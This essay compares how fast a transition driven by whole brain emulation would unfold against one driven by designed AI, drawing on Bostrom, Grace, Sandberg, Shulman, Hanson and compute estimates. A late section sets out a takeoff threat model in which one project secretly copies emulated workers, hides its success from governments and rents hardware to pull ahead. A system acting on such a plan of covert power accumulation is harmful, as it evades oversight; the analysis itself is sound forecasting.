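# Whole brain emulation or AI: which transition would be slower?

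## The two transitions and four ways to measure their pace

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical way to make a machine mind by copying a human one. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model and run the model, which should then behave as that brain would. The other main route to machine minds is to design and train an AI without copying a brain, as companies do with today's language models. Either route could lead to a transition, meaning the period in which machine minds go from marginal to dominant in research and the economy.

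In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that the transition might be slower if machine intelligence came through emulation. That would count in emulation's favour, at least if a slower change gives people more time to respond when something goes wrong. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, replied in 2015 that it wasn't clear emulation would be slower. "Slower" can mean several things, and Bostrom and Grace were not always using the word in the same sense.

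### How an emulation would be made

Bostrom had already worked on the subject with his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg. Their roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), followed a 2007 workshop of neuroscientists and specialists in microscopy and computing. It describes emulation as a process of scanning, translation and then simulation.

To scan a brain, technicians would fix and embed the preserved tissue so that its structure holds, stain it, and image it finely enough to show the synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. The roadmap covers scanning a living brain without destroying it only in an appendix.

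Translation means turning a very large set of images into a working model. Software has to line the images up, remove noise and fill in missing data. It then has to trace each cell through the stack, find its synapses, identify its type and estimate the numbers that govern its behaviour, such as how strongly each synapse acts. The engineers also need the local rules for how each part of the brain changes in response to its neighbours, both from moment to moment and over the minutes to days in which synapses strengthen or weaken. Without the slower rules, the copy could perhaps hold a conversation but could not learn much from it.

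In the simulation stage, a computer repeatedly applies those rules to the model. The copy also needs a body and surroundings, since a brain with no input would not behave like the person it came from. Sandberg (2014) allows for either a virtual body or a real one.

This plan depends heavily on Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it works as a whole. The engineers would need to know how a given piece of cortex is wired and how it responds to signals, but not why it is organised that way or how the parts add up to intelligence. If the hypothesis is wrong, emulation has to wait for a theory of the brain, and it looks much more like ordinary AI research.

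What separates an emulation from a mere simulation is its insides. In Sandberg and Bostrom's formal version, a system has a state x(t) that changes with its input I according to

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),

and it produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system has its own state X, its own dynamics F and its own output function G. It simulates the first system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the first system if, in addition, F is the same as f once you relabel the states. So a simulation can get the right outputs by any means, while an emulation has to get them through the same internal steps. A language model that learned to imitate somebody's letters perfectly would be a simulation of the letter-writer at best.

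No model of a brain could pass a strict version of this test. Even a circuit of three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until the outputs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore use a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. A copy that meets this standard does something the original could have done, though perhaps not what it would have done on that occasion.

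They also distinguish a model that produces a mind of some sort from one that reproduces a particular mind, which they call a person emulation. Here, "emulation" alone means person emulation. Grace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* that a cruder copy might be humanlike without being anyone in particular, or might do some human tasks while being quite alien otherwise. How much detail a good copy needs is an open question. Grace cites the physicist Richard Jones, who holds that emulation is infeasible because engineers would have to model the brain molecule by molecule. Sandberg himself called emulation far beyond current capabilities and possibly infeasible even in theory.

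### De novo AI and brain-inspired AI

De novo AI is AI that people design and train without copying a particular brain. A language model, for example, begins as a large set of more or less random numbers, and a training procedure adjusts them until the model predicts text well. The trained model can contain a great deal of information about people and still work very differently from a person.

Brain-inspired AI, also called neuromorphic AI, sits between emulation and de novo AI. It borrows algorithms or structures from brains but doesn't copy a particular person, which distinguishes it from emulation. Its boundary with de novo AI is less clear, because the artificial neural networks behind language models also took their basic idea from neurons.

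That boundary matters because a project that aims for emulation can produce brain-inspired AI instead. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results from emulation research to be useful for pattern recognition and for AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects to the research for this reason, arguing that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems on the way to emulation would be bad because it would speed up AI without producing an emulated person. (The percentages are illustrative and not based on any measurement.) If that happened, the transition would come from brain-inspired AI, and we could learn little about it from the pace of an emulation transition.

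### Bostrom's claim and Grace's doubt

Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* discusses whether people should promote emulation research. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 27* (Grace, 2015), the chapter lists three putative benefits of emulation: better-understood performance, the inheritance of human values, and a slower takeoff. Takeoff is the growth in machine capability from roughly human level to far beyond it.

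Grace says in the summary that it isn't clear why emulation would be slower, then gives two possible reasons for the slower takeoff, each with a "perhaps". Emulations might be less efficient than AI, which would leave less hardware overhang (spare computing power available when the first machine mind works). Or emulations might be faster and more numerous than humans but not qualitatively much better.

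Grace's own objection, in the fifth of six notes under the summary, is that it "seems unclear that an emulation transition would be slower than an AI transition." Grace adds that there is an "unusual reason to expect abrupt progress" with emulation, but gives that reason only through a link.

The link most likely led to *Discontinuous paths*. The main evidence is that this short post uses the same words, describing emulation as an "unusual possibility for an abrupt jump" because its makers would be stealing a technology from nature instead of designing it. The authorship also fits, since the post is a copy of a comment Grace left in the reading group's discussion of AI and emulation, which began in September 2014.

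In that post, Grace observes that technological progress almost always goes smoothly and that emulation looks like an exception. Many people also expect a sudden jump from AI, for entirely different reasons, and Grace finds the coincidence strange and asks whether something common explains it. The post doesn't finish the argument or estimate which jump would be bigger. So Grace probably meant "unclear" literally in the 2015 note, denying that Bostrom had shown emulation to be slower and offering one consideration on the other side.

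### Four things "slower" can mean

The simplest measure is the date of arrival, by which a technology that first works in 2060 is slower than one that first works in 2030. In 2014 Grace summarised Bostrom's view that the technologies for emulation looked attainable by very roughly mid-century. Specialists disagreed about whether emulation would play any part. Bostrom and Vincent Müller had asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence chose emulation, compared with 0% of the most cited authors in AI. In 2026 de novo AI is far ahead, with language models doing paid work in software and research while nobody has emulated a human brain. Much of the comparison is therefore either counterfactual or about emulations that people would build with AI's help. *Will whole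 brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work.

Another measure is abruptness, the size of the jump in usable capability when a technology first works. This measure needs a threshold, because all progress is jumpy if you look closely enough. In the 2014 discussion, a commenter gave the height of the world's tallest building as an example of a discontinuous trend. Grace replied that new records usually beat old ones by around 10%, and that even the latest, about 60% taller than a predecessor from seven years earlier, was more or less incremental. Grace thought that people who speak of discontinuous progress in AI mean something like a hundredfold improvement on a relevant measure in a short time, or a machine that goes from having no value to being more useful than a person.

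A different quantity is the speed of growth afterwards, and this is what "takeoff" properly refers to. The clock starts at roughly human level and stops at superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field of interest. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long this takes, as *Superintelligence 6*, on an earlier chapter of the book, reports:

| Class of takeoff | Time from human level to superintelligence |
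|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries |
| Moderate | Months or years |
| Fast | Minutes to days |

The classes leave a gap between days and months, which suggests that Bostrom meant them as rough types rather than a scale. They distinguish takeoffs by the kind of response that remains possible. A government can pass laws and found agencies during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it would have to rely on whatever was already in place.

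Finally, warning time is the time between clear public signs that a transition is coming and its start. An abrupt transition can still have a long warning time. If an emulation project published every month what fraction of a brain it had scanned and modelled, everyone could see the first working copy coming for years, even if it was a huge jump in what machines can do. Sandberg and Bostrom made a related point in 2008 when they wrote that emulation has a well-defined goal, whereas AI had no clear metric of the distance to success. A technology can also improve in small steps while observers misjudge how far it has got. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this possibility in reply to Grace's comment. He suggested that the trouble with AI may be less that progress is very fast than that people don't realise how far they have come, since it could be hard to tell what a near-human intelligence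 is doing even while watching it think.

### A later arrival, a bigger jump and slower growth

A single verdict on pace can be badly misleading. In an invented example, two technologies, A and B, each produce machines that do an engineer's work, and each exists in a world without the other.

Technology A goes on sale in 2030, when a machine does a sixteenth of an engineer's work. Its output doubles every year, so it does a quarter of an engineer's work in 2032 and all of it in 2034. Its output keeps doubling every year after that. Technology B does nothing useful for decades. In 2049 its developers announce that the last missing component works, and in 2050 the first complete machine does everything an engineer does. Its output then doubles every five years.

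Growing from one engineer's output to a hundred times that takes about 6.64 doublings, which is a little under seven years for A and about 33 years for B.

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches one engineer | 2034 | 2050 |
| Jump in the year before that | From half an engineer to one | From nothing to one |
| Time from one engineer to a hundred | Just under 7 years | About 33 years |
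| Warning time | 4 years | 1 year |

B arrives later and has a slower takeoff. If we use the output of a hundred engineers as a stand-in for superintelligence, A's takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's classes and B's is slow. But B is also more abrupt and gives a quarter of the warning that A does. Two people could therefore disagree about which technology is "slower" and both be correct, depending on what they need time for. A labour ministry that needs time to prepare for the first machines would much rather face A, because it could practise on weak versions for four years. A safety regulator that expects to make mistakes and wants time to correct them as the machines improve would rather face B.

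Bostrom and Grace are also partly discussing different stages of the transition. The reasons for a slower takeoff in Grace's summary, less spare hardware and minds that are no better than human in kind, are mostly about growth after arrival, while Grace's reason for doubt is about the jump at arrival. Emulation could be like B, in which case both would be right. But they do contradict each other on abruptness, because Grace reports in another of the *Superintelligence 27* notes that Bostrom expects abrupt progress to be possible for AI and not for emulation.

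A faithful copy of a capable adult, running at normal speed, is at human level on its first day. A takeoff in Bostrom's sense starts at human level, so the jump from nothing useful to that level happens before the takeoff and cannot shorten it. This holds only if the first emulation is roughly equivalent to one person. If its owners can run ten thousand copies that same week, or one copy at a thousand times human speed, the jump goes past human level and covers part of the takeoff too. Which happens depends on how much computing power is available when the first emulation works and how much each copy needs.

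## Spare computing power at the moment of arrival

When a machine mind first works, the available computers might be able to run only one copy, adding roughly one worker to the world, or a million copies of the same mind, adding a workforce. The spare capacity in the second case is called a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while suitable hardware is still expensive, so the early machines stay rare.

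Grace's first possible reason for a slower emulation takeoff was that inefficient emulations would leave less spare computing power, or "overhang". Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg had worked out the general argument about overhang four years before *Superintelligence* was published.

### Early and soft, or late and sharp

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a forecast by several AI researchers. They expected steady improvement in chips to make processing power beyond that of a human brain cheap within several decades. Somebody would then probably write the software for human-level AI within another two decades, and so probably before 2060. Sandberg's blog post about his and Shulman's talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), adds the premise that human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve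 machines.

Sandberg found the claim about chips plausible. Critics usually attacked the step from good hardware to good software, so he and Shulman looked at how much AI had benefited from faster computers. Chess, text processing and computer vision had benefited, but in many fields the link between hardware and progress was weak. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Sandberg suspected that progress in AI depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to do one after another. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten.

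What happens at arrival depends on whether hardware or software was the bottleneck. If it was hardware, researchers already know roughly how to write the program and are waiting for a big enough machine. The first project to succeed therefore uses about the largest computer it can afford, which leaves little computing power for a second copy. Running more minds requires more chips, so the intelligence explosion at first goes no faster than the growth of hardware.

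If software is the last obstacle to human-level AI, chips will have kept improving for years after they were good enough, and there will be far more computing power than one mind needs. The developers can immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version. Anna Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, argued that in this case the first human-level program may be able to run much faster than a person as soon as it exists.

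An early arrival should therefore be soft and a late one sharp, and Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a late but soft arrival. He also thought a late arrival would be more dangerous, because few people would be prepared after years of disappointing progress, there would be little time to make the machines safe, and the advantage of going first would tempt developers to compromise on safety.

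The argument is weakest where it goes from many copies to fast growth. AI researchers need computers for their experiments, and a thousand new researchers with no new chips might spend much of their time waiting. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out an economist's version of this objection. If progress Y depends on research labour L and computing C, and both have equal weight, a standard formula is

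Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ).

A negative ρ means neither input can fully replace the other. For ρ = −0.2, Forethought gives a ceiling of about 30 times the current pace, however many researchers there are. (With equal weights the exact ceiling is 2⁵, or 32.) A thirtyfold acceleration would still be enormous, so on these numbers the objection limits how fast progress could get but doesn't rule out a sharp takeoff.

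### The number of minds as a ratio

Let H be the computing power available for running machine minds when the first one works, and h the computing power one mind needs to run at human speed. The number of minds that can run at once is then

N = H/h.

In the hardware-limited case, H is barely larger than h, so N is close to 1. In the software-limited case, if H doubles every d years and the software arrives L years after the hardware was first good enough, then N = 2^(L/d). For example, if H doubles every two years and the software is 20 years late, the transition would start with 1,024 minds.

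N can keep rising after arrival, either because people make more chips or because they find ways to run each mind with less computing power. Its growth rate is that of H plus the rate at which h falls. Shulman and Sandberg's soft case therefore depends on h staying roughly constant.

If emulation and AI arrived at the same moment with the same hardware available, H would cancel out, and the ratio of AI minds to emulated ones would be h for an emulation divided by h for an AI. If an emulation needed a thousand times as much computing power as an AI, there would be a thousandth as many emulations. This argument from inefficiency assumes that H is the same for both and that h does not change.

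### Why a copied brain would need more

An emulation has to reproduce what the brain's cells do, including activity that doesn't affect the quality of the thinking, while a de novo AI only has to do the tasks.

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil made an early estimate of the gap between the computing power needed for emulation and for AI. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports that he counted about 10¹⁶ synaptic transactions per second in a brain and 10³ calculations for each, so emulation would need 10¹⁹ calculations per second. He thought 10¹⁶ would be enough for programs that do the same job as each brain region without modelling all its parts.

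Joseph Carlsmith later studied the lower of these quantities in much more detail, in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate how much computing power would match what the brain can do. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second is enough, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary. A $10,000 graphics chip of the time could do up to 10¹⁴, so reaching 10¹⁵ would take about ten of them. He warns in the report that memory and the speed of access to it also limit what a computer can do.

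The figures for emulation itself are higher and vary much more. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists three from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap: 10¹⁸ operations per second for a network of simple spiking neurons, 10²² for a model of the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ for one that includes their metabolism. Even the lowest is a thousand times Carlsmith's middle figure, the same gap Kurzweil found.

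### What one emulation might cost in 2026

Binder's 2026 post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* converts such figures into chips and dollars. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres.

This estimate assumes a model brain with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, updated 10,000 times a second. Each neuron is split into five electrical compartments, and the synapses change strength only temporarily. Running the model at human speed takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 98% of them for synapses. An H100 chip can do about 67 trillion operations per second on such irregular work, so the arithmetic alone would need about 209,000 of them.

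If the computer reads every synapse at every time step, moving data between memory and processor raises the requirement to between 400,000 and a million chips. But most of that work is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second on average. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, which Binder estimates reduces the requirement by a factor of 10 to 50. Storing numbers less precisely reduces it further.

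After that the limit is memory capacity, since the computer has to store the state of every synapse, even inactive ones. Binder estimates that this takes about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes), including extra memory for the update rules, the slower changes that learning depends on. At 80 gigabytes per chip, that requires roughly 40,000 H100s. Deleting the weakest synapses might reduce this to 20,000, Binder's central figure, or even 10,000, although nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work properly without them.

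Binder takes H, the world's stock of H100-equivalents, from the AI 2027 forecast, which projects 40 million by the end of 2026. If each emulation needs 20,000 of them, the whole stock could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of it could run 20. At $2 per chip-hour, one emulation costs $40,000 an hour. If it runs at between one and five times human speed on the same chips, an hour of one person's work costs between $8,000 and $40,000. Binder compares that with $200 an hour for a senior knowledge worker.

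The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model, at 8 to 16 chips per copy. With 1% of the world's stock of chips, one could run either 20 emulated people or 25,000 to 50,000 AI instances. The number of instances needed to do one person's work varies greatly with the work. Binder also expects models to grow, and if one instance needs 100 chips, the hardware for one emulation could run only about 200 instances. Still, the argument from inefficiency looks strong on these numbers, because 20 extra researchers would hardly change the pace of progress.

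### How far to trust the estimate

Binder says that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the post's appendices, and the detailed chip accounting is in one of them. The inputs are easier to check, because most of them come from a long technical review, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. (They used language models too, for literature searches and some first drafts, and say that they reviewed the results.)

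Binder's main quantities match those in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. On the report's website, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation would need about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. At 80 gigabytes per H100, that much memory would require 12,500 to 37,500 H100s, almost the same as Binder's range.

They compare the human brain with Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, using its theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed Colossus could run about seven copies of the model brain, but at Binder's figure for usable speed it couldn't run one without the event-driven savings. Binder's use of usable speed seems better, because *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which reports a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, found that actual performance was far below peak because scattered spikes make poor use of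 a graphics chip's memory.

They are also more optimistic about event-driven programs, and say that total computing falls by "several orders of magnitude" even if the neurons themselves still update at every tick. That can't be right for the human brain if Binder has read their data correctly. The neurons alone would need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about a 47th of the original total, so savings on synapses can't reduce the total by more than a factor of about 47.

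The biggest doubt about h is biological. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much detail a faithful copy needs. Their model leaves out chemical signals that act across whole regions, the glial cells around the neurons, and any ability to form new memories. Binder can accommodate memory formation but can't supply the rules for it.

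*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a real run of 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and almost 119 when they fired about 30 times. Memory per chip limited how many neurons could fit, which supports Binder's view of the bottleneck. But Binder needs about three and a half times as many synapses, in a more complicated model, to run at least 65 times faster on perhaps 20,000 chips. H100s may be better than the chips in that experiment, but most of the improvement would have to come from software that nobody has demonstrated at this scale.

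### A later arrival has more hardware

Binder's figure of 20 is the number of emulations that 1% of the world's chips could run at the end of 2026. Nobody will have an emulation by then, and H will be larger when somebody does.

Binder uses a projection in which the world's stock of chips grows from 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.4 times a year. If that continued, eight or nine years of growth would offset an inefficiency of 1,250 to 2,500 times, so emulation arriving that much later than AI would start with as many minds as AI did. Growth that fast probably can't last, but even if the stock doubled only every two years, offsetting the inefficiency would take a little over 20 years. At that rate, 1% of the world's chips in 2046 could run about 20,000 emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people now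 work directly on brain emulation, so a few thousand copies of one good specialist would quickly transform the field.

This objection is strong against anyone who infers a slow takeoff from today's costs. But H is growing because companies are buying chips to train and run AI. If AI had stalled and emulation came first, they would have much less reason to buy them, and the stock in 2046 could be far smaller. If AI had not stalled, emulations would have to compete with it for chips, and an owner would have to give up over a thousand AI instances to run one emulated person. Binder calls even 1% a generous share. Most of the hardware would therefore be unavailable for emulation and wouldn't count toward N.

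### Cheaper copies after the first one

N can also grow if h falls, and h could probably fall a long way after the first emulation. Its makers would care mainly about whether it worked. They might well update every synapse at every tick, because that is simpler and easier to check, and pay for the 400,000 chips this required. If they later rewrote the program to be event-driven and it needed only 40,000, they could run ten copies on the same chips. N would then grow much faster than hardware, and Shulman and Sandberg's soft case would fail even though the first emulation had used every chip its makers could afford.

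The saving isn't guaranteed. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that some detailed neuron models are hard to make event-driven because they change continuously, and that keeping track of events in a dense, busy network can cancel the gains. Engineers could also make many of these improvements before there is a person to run, by practising on animal brains or artificial test networks. The saving would then come before arrival, and N would start higher. Binder's range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips already includes the event-driven saving, so applying it to those figures would count it twice.

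A larger reduction might come from distillation, or training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. Binder's central estimate after the savings is about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, 600 times Carlsmith's middle figure for matching the brain's abilities, so there may be much more computation to remove. But the smaller network might be only a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. Binder guesses that distillation could capture the next few seconds of a person's behaviour with fairly little computation, but is much less confident that it could capture how their beliefs and memories develop over months or years.

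AI also gets cheaper to run, so h falls for AI as well as for emulation. But if the argument from inefficiency is right, emulation would start out very wasteful, so its h may be able to fall further.

### If neuroscience is the bottleneck

Sandberg ended his 2010 post by suggesting that if AI was likely to arrive late and abruptly, people might do better to bring on a different transition earlier, by working harder on scanning and the neuroscience that emulation needs. He hoped that hardware would limit emulation and so make that transition gradual. But he conceded that the neuroscience might stall, and that "hardware overhang applies to brain emulations too." Chips keep improving during the wait, whether the missing piece is a program or a fact about synapses.

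Recent evidence supports the concession. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Zanichelli and colleagues think a cluster like Colossus could already run their more detailed human-scale model. If that model has enough detail, the hardware for a first emulation already exists, and every further year of waiting for the biological data adds to the overhang.

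It may not have enough detail. The table converts the estimates of computing power per mind into H100s at Binder's usable speed, then divides the projected 2026 world stock by the result. It counts only arithmetic and leaves out memory limits and event-driven savings.

| Estimate | Operations per second | H100s per mind | Minds on 40 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, matching the brain's abilities | 10¹⁵ | 15 | 2.7 million |
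| Sandberg and Bostrom, simple spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 15,000 | 2,700 |
| Binder's starting model | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 209,000 | 190 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behaviour | 10²² | 150 million | 0.3 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolism | 10²⁵ | 150 billion | 0.0003 |

If a good copy needs no more than Binder's starting model, emulation already has an overhang. If it needs the full electrical detail of Sandberg and Bostrom's middle level, all the world's chips together couldn't run one emulation at human speed. Hardware could then still be the last piece to arrive, and the first emulation would run alone on a very expensive machine, as the argument for a slow takeoff requires. So the argument from inefficiency is strongest if brains are much harder to copy than current models imply. But that would also put emulation a long way off and give people many more years to find more efficient ways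 to run it.

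## How fast things could change after the first emulation

The supply of chips limits how many emulations can run, but a takeoff also depends on what each of them can do. Grace's second possible reason for a slower takeoff was that emulations might be faster and more numerous than people without being qualitatively much better. A takeoff in Bostrom's sense ends at superintelligence, and ten thousand copies of a good engineer are still only good engineers. (*Superintelligence* does allow for a collective kind, in which a large enough organisation of ordinary minds far outperforms any that exists now. That would take a great many copies working well together.)

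### A perfect copy is no cleverer than the original

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls a method of producing intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible, because after training one capable system, a developer can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Biological reproduction doesn't look extendible because, as Chalmers points out, having better sex won't give people much more intelligent children.

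Better scans and neuron models make an emulation more accurate, but a perfectly accurate emulation is only as intelligent as the person it was copied from. Its makers also need some other method to get past human level.

Chalmers suggests that emulations running on fast hardware might build a better AI, that engineers might modify emulations to be more intelligent, and that studying them might show how thinking works. He expects a method like emulation to lead to an extendible one "soon after", which he defines as "within decades", so his argument is compatible with what Bostrom classes as a slow takeoff.

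How soon engineers could improve an emulation depends on how well they understand it. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson describes an early period in which emulations are opaque boxes that their owners can run or leave off. Owners can't merge two copies that have diverged or extract the part that handles music. Hanson assumes this partly to keep the analysis simple, and allows that a later period could be different. In 2008, he argued that people would find the easy improvements to minds first and that, judging by his experience in AI research, the rest would be very hard.

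Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it as a whole. If they do, they will have a working mind without knowing why it works. They may find out fairly soon, though, because a working emulation would be a better research tool than any neuroscience has had. Researchers could pause it, change one synapse and rerun the same period.

### An economy of copied workers

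The quality argument has little bearing on how fast an economy could grow with minds of ordinary quality. Hanson starts from the premise that the supply of workers now limits growth. Factories can make machines quickly, but the number of workers grows slowly, and a worker with 1,000 machines isn't much more productive than one with 500. If factories could also make a substitute for the worker, that limit would disappear.

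A textbook formula shows the difference. Let output Y depend on capital K and labour L according to

Y = K^(1/3) L^(2/3).

If capital doubles while labour stays the same, output rises by only 26%, but if both double, output doubles. Emulations turn labour into something an investor can buy, so labour can grow along with capital and the diminishing returns disappear. The growth rate then depends on how long capital takes to produce output equal to its own value. If the capital stock is worth v years of output and owners reinvest everything, the economy doubles every 0.69v years.

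Hanson suggests that such an economy could double every month, every week or even faster, compared with about every 15 years now. In the talk he calls these figures "not a crazy thing to imagine" but doesn't derive them. By the formula, doubling every month would require the whole stock of machines, including chip factories, to pay for itself in about six weeks. In rich countries today the capital stock is worth several years of output, and a chip factory alone takes years to build. Cheap labour would help, but it would have to shorten these times enormously for the economy to double every month.

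In the 2008 discussion, Hanson also argued from history that growth had moved to a faster rate with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and he expected emulation to cause another such increase. He put the increase from farming at about two orders of magnitude. Going from 15 years to one month is a 180-fold increase, which is roughly similar, while going to one week is 780-fold. With so few past cases, I would treat the month as a possibility worth planning for and the week as little more than a guess.

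Wages fall in this economy because owners keep making copies as long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, and competition pushes pay down towards that cost. A human who does the same work can't charge more than the copy does. Hanson thinks people could still live comfortably on investments, because even a small holding soon becomes large if it doubles with the economy. People with no investments would need somebody to support them.

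These changes can't start while emulations cost more than the people they replace. At Binder's prices, an emulated person's work would have to become 40 to 200 times cheaper to match a senior knowledge worker at $200 an hour. In the 2008 discussion, the economist James Miller described a period when emulations would be this uneconomical. He suggested that a group with $300 million could rent roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours, just to prove that it had made an emulation. He guessed that this first emulation might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one second, so the group would get 100 hours of thought for its money.

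Miller thought years would pass between that demonstration and an economy dominated by emulations, and that everybody would know what was coming. He didn't find this long warning reassuring. He expected governments to spend trillions racing to make emulations cheap, and to take large risks to win.

### Whether one project could pull ahead

Hanson expected the whole economy to grow fast but thought it unlikely that one group would pull away from the rest. He gave his reasons in *Emulations Go Foom*, a November 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Carl Shulman disagreed with nearly all of them.

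In Hanson's scenario, dozens of groups try to make an emulation once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most fail within a decade. When one succeeds, investors put much more money into its rivals. Hanson doubts that the leader would be much more than a year ahead, because he can't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain. The leader then looks for ways to cut the cost, checking each time that the emulation stays sane, and starts selling when the price falls well below human wages. Regulators and customers take months or years to adjust, and meanwhile the leader's methods leak. Hanson thinks leaks explain why the first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads over their neighbours than humans had over chimpanzees.

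Shulman replied the same day with *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. He argued that once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the leading project can stop hiring and copy its own best engineers. Those copies reduce the computing power each emulation needs, so the same hardware can run more of them.

He put this into a small model. Let s be the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years spent on improving emulations. If N emulated researchers are at work, then

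ds/dt = N = H/h,

where H is now the project's own hardware, and h, the hardware each mind needs, falls as s grows. (Shulman writes the model in terms of efficiency, which is 1/h.) If every doubling of s halves h, knowledge grows exponentially. If h falls more steeply than that, growth keeps accelerating until something else runs out, and if it falls less steeply, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

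Shulman says a tenfold increase in hardware would turn steady growth into an "immediate explosion". His equation doesn't quite support this, because as long as H is constant, ten times the hardware produces the same sequence of improvements in a tenth of the time. It can't turn a process that is slowing down into one that is speeding up. Still, ten years of progress compressed into one would look like an explosion to anyone outside the project.

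The size of N matters a great deal. Suppose a project employed 5,000 people for ten years before it succeeded, so s is 50,000 researcher-years. The table shows how long different numbers of copies, working at human speed and with no further savings, would take to add another 50,000. It uses Binder's prices and projected chip stock for the end of 2026, so an emulation that costs $200 an hour uses 100 chips.

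| Hardware | Cost of one emulation | Copies | Time to double the stock of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the world's chips | $40,000 an hour | 20 | 2,500 years |
| All the world's chips | $40,000 an hour | 2,000 | 25 years |
| 1% of the world's chips | $200 an hour | 4,000 | 12.5 years |
| All the world's chips | $200 an hour | 400,000 | 6.5 weeks |

The original 5,000 humans would take ten years. So at Binder's costs, copying the staff adds almost nothing. Even when emulations cost no more than people, a project with 1% of the chips would only roughly double its workforce. Shulman's "many millions" of copies would require either much cheaper emulations or far more chips.

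Shulman discussed where the hardware would come from. A government could hand over much of its country's computing capacity, and he thought governments would seize the technology from any private firm that let its success become known. A firm that kept quiet could have fast emulations write music, games and books, sell them online without saying who made them, and rent more computers with the money. The government's computers would get the project closer to the last row of the table than the rented ones would.

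Hanson's main reply was that research has an opportunity cost. A firm that uses its emulations for research gives up the money it could have earned by renting them out, so the research isn't as cheap as it looks. He added that other rich firms can pay for research too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who also took part, answered that whoever has the cheapest emulations gets the cheapest research. Shulman added that while the method is secret, rivals can't rent an emulation at any price, and selling one would put the secret at risk.

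I think Shulman has the stronger argument for as long as the secret holds. Forgone rent costs the leader money, but it doesn't help a rival who has no emulations. It is much less clear how long the secret would hold. Shulman noted that the Manhattan Project kept its secrets from the Nazis more successfully than from the Soviet Union, because many of its scientists sympathised with communism.

Hanson's growth rates also make a short lead more important than he allowed. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, a one-year lead makes the leader about 5% larger. If the leader's economy doubles every month, it grows 4,096-fold in a year and eightfold in three months. A leader couldn't grow that fast alone, since it would need to buy chips and electricity from others and sell to them. Hanson's year also starts with the first working emulation, when emulations may still be too expensive to matter.

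Shulman and Hanson then argued about loyalty. Shulman thought a state could scan a few carefully chosen people, test their copies exhaustively, and staff an army and a police force with those copies. Hanson said Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". He replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and that profit-seeking firms would choose people for their sanity and earning power.

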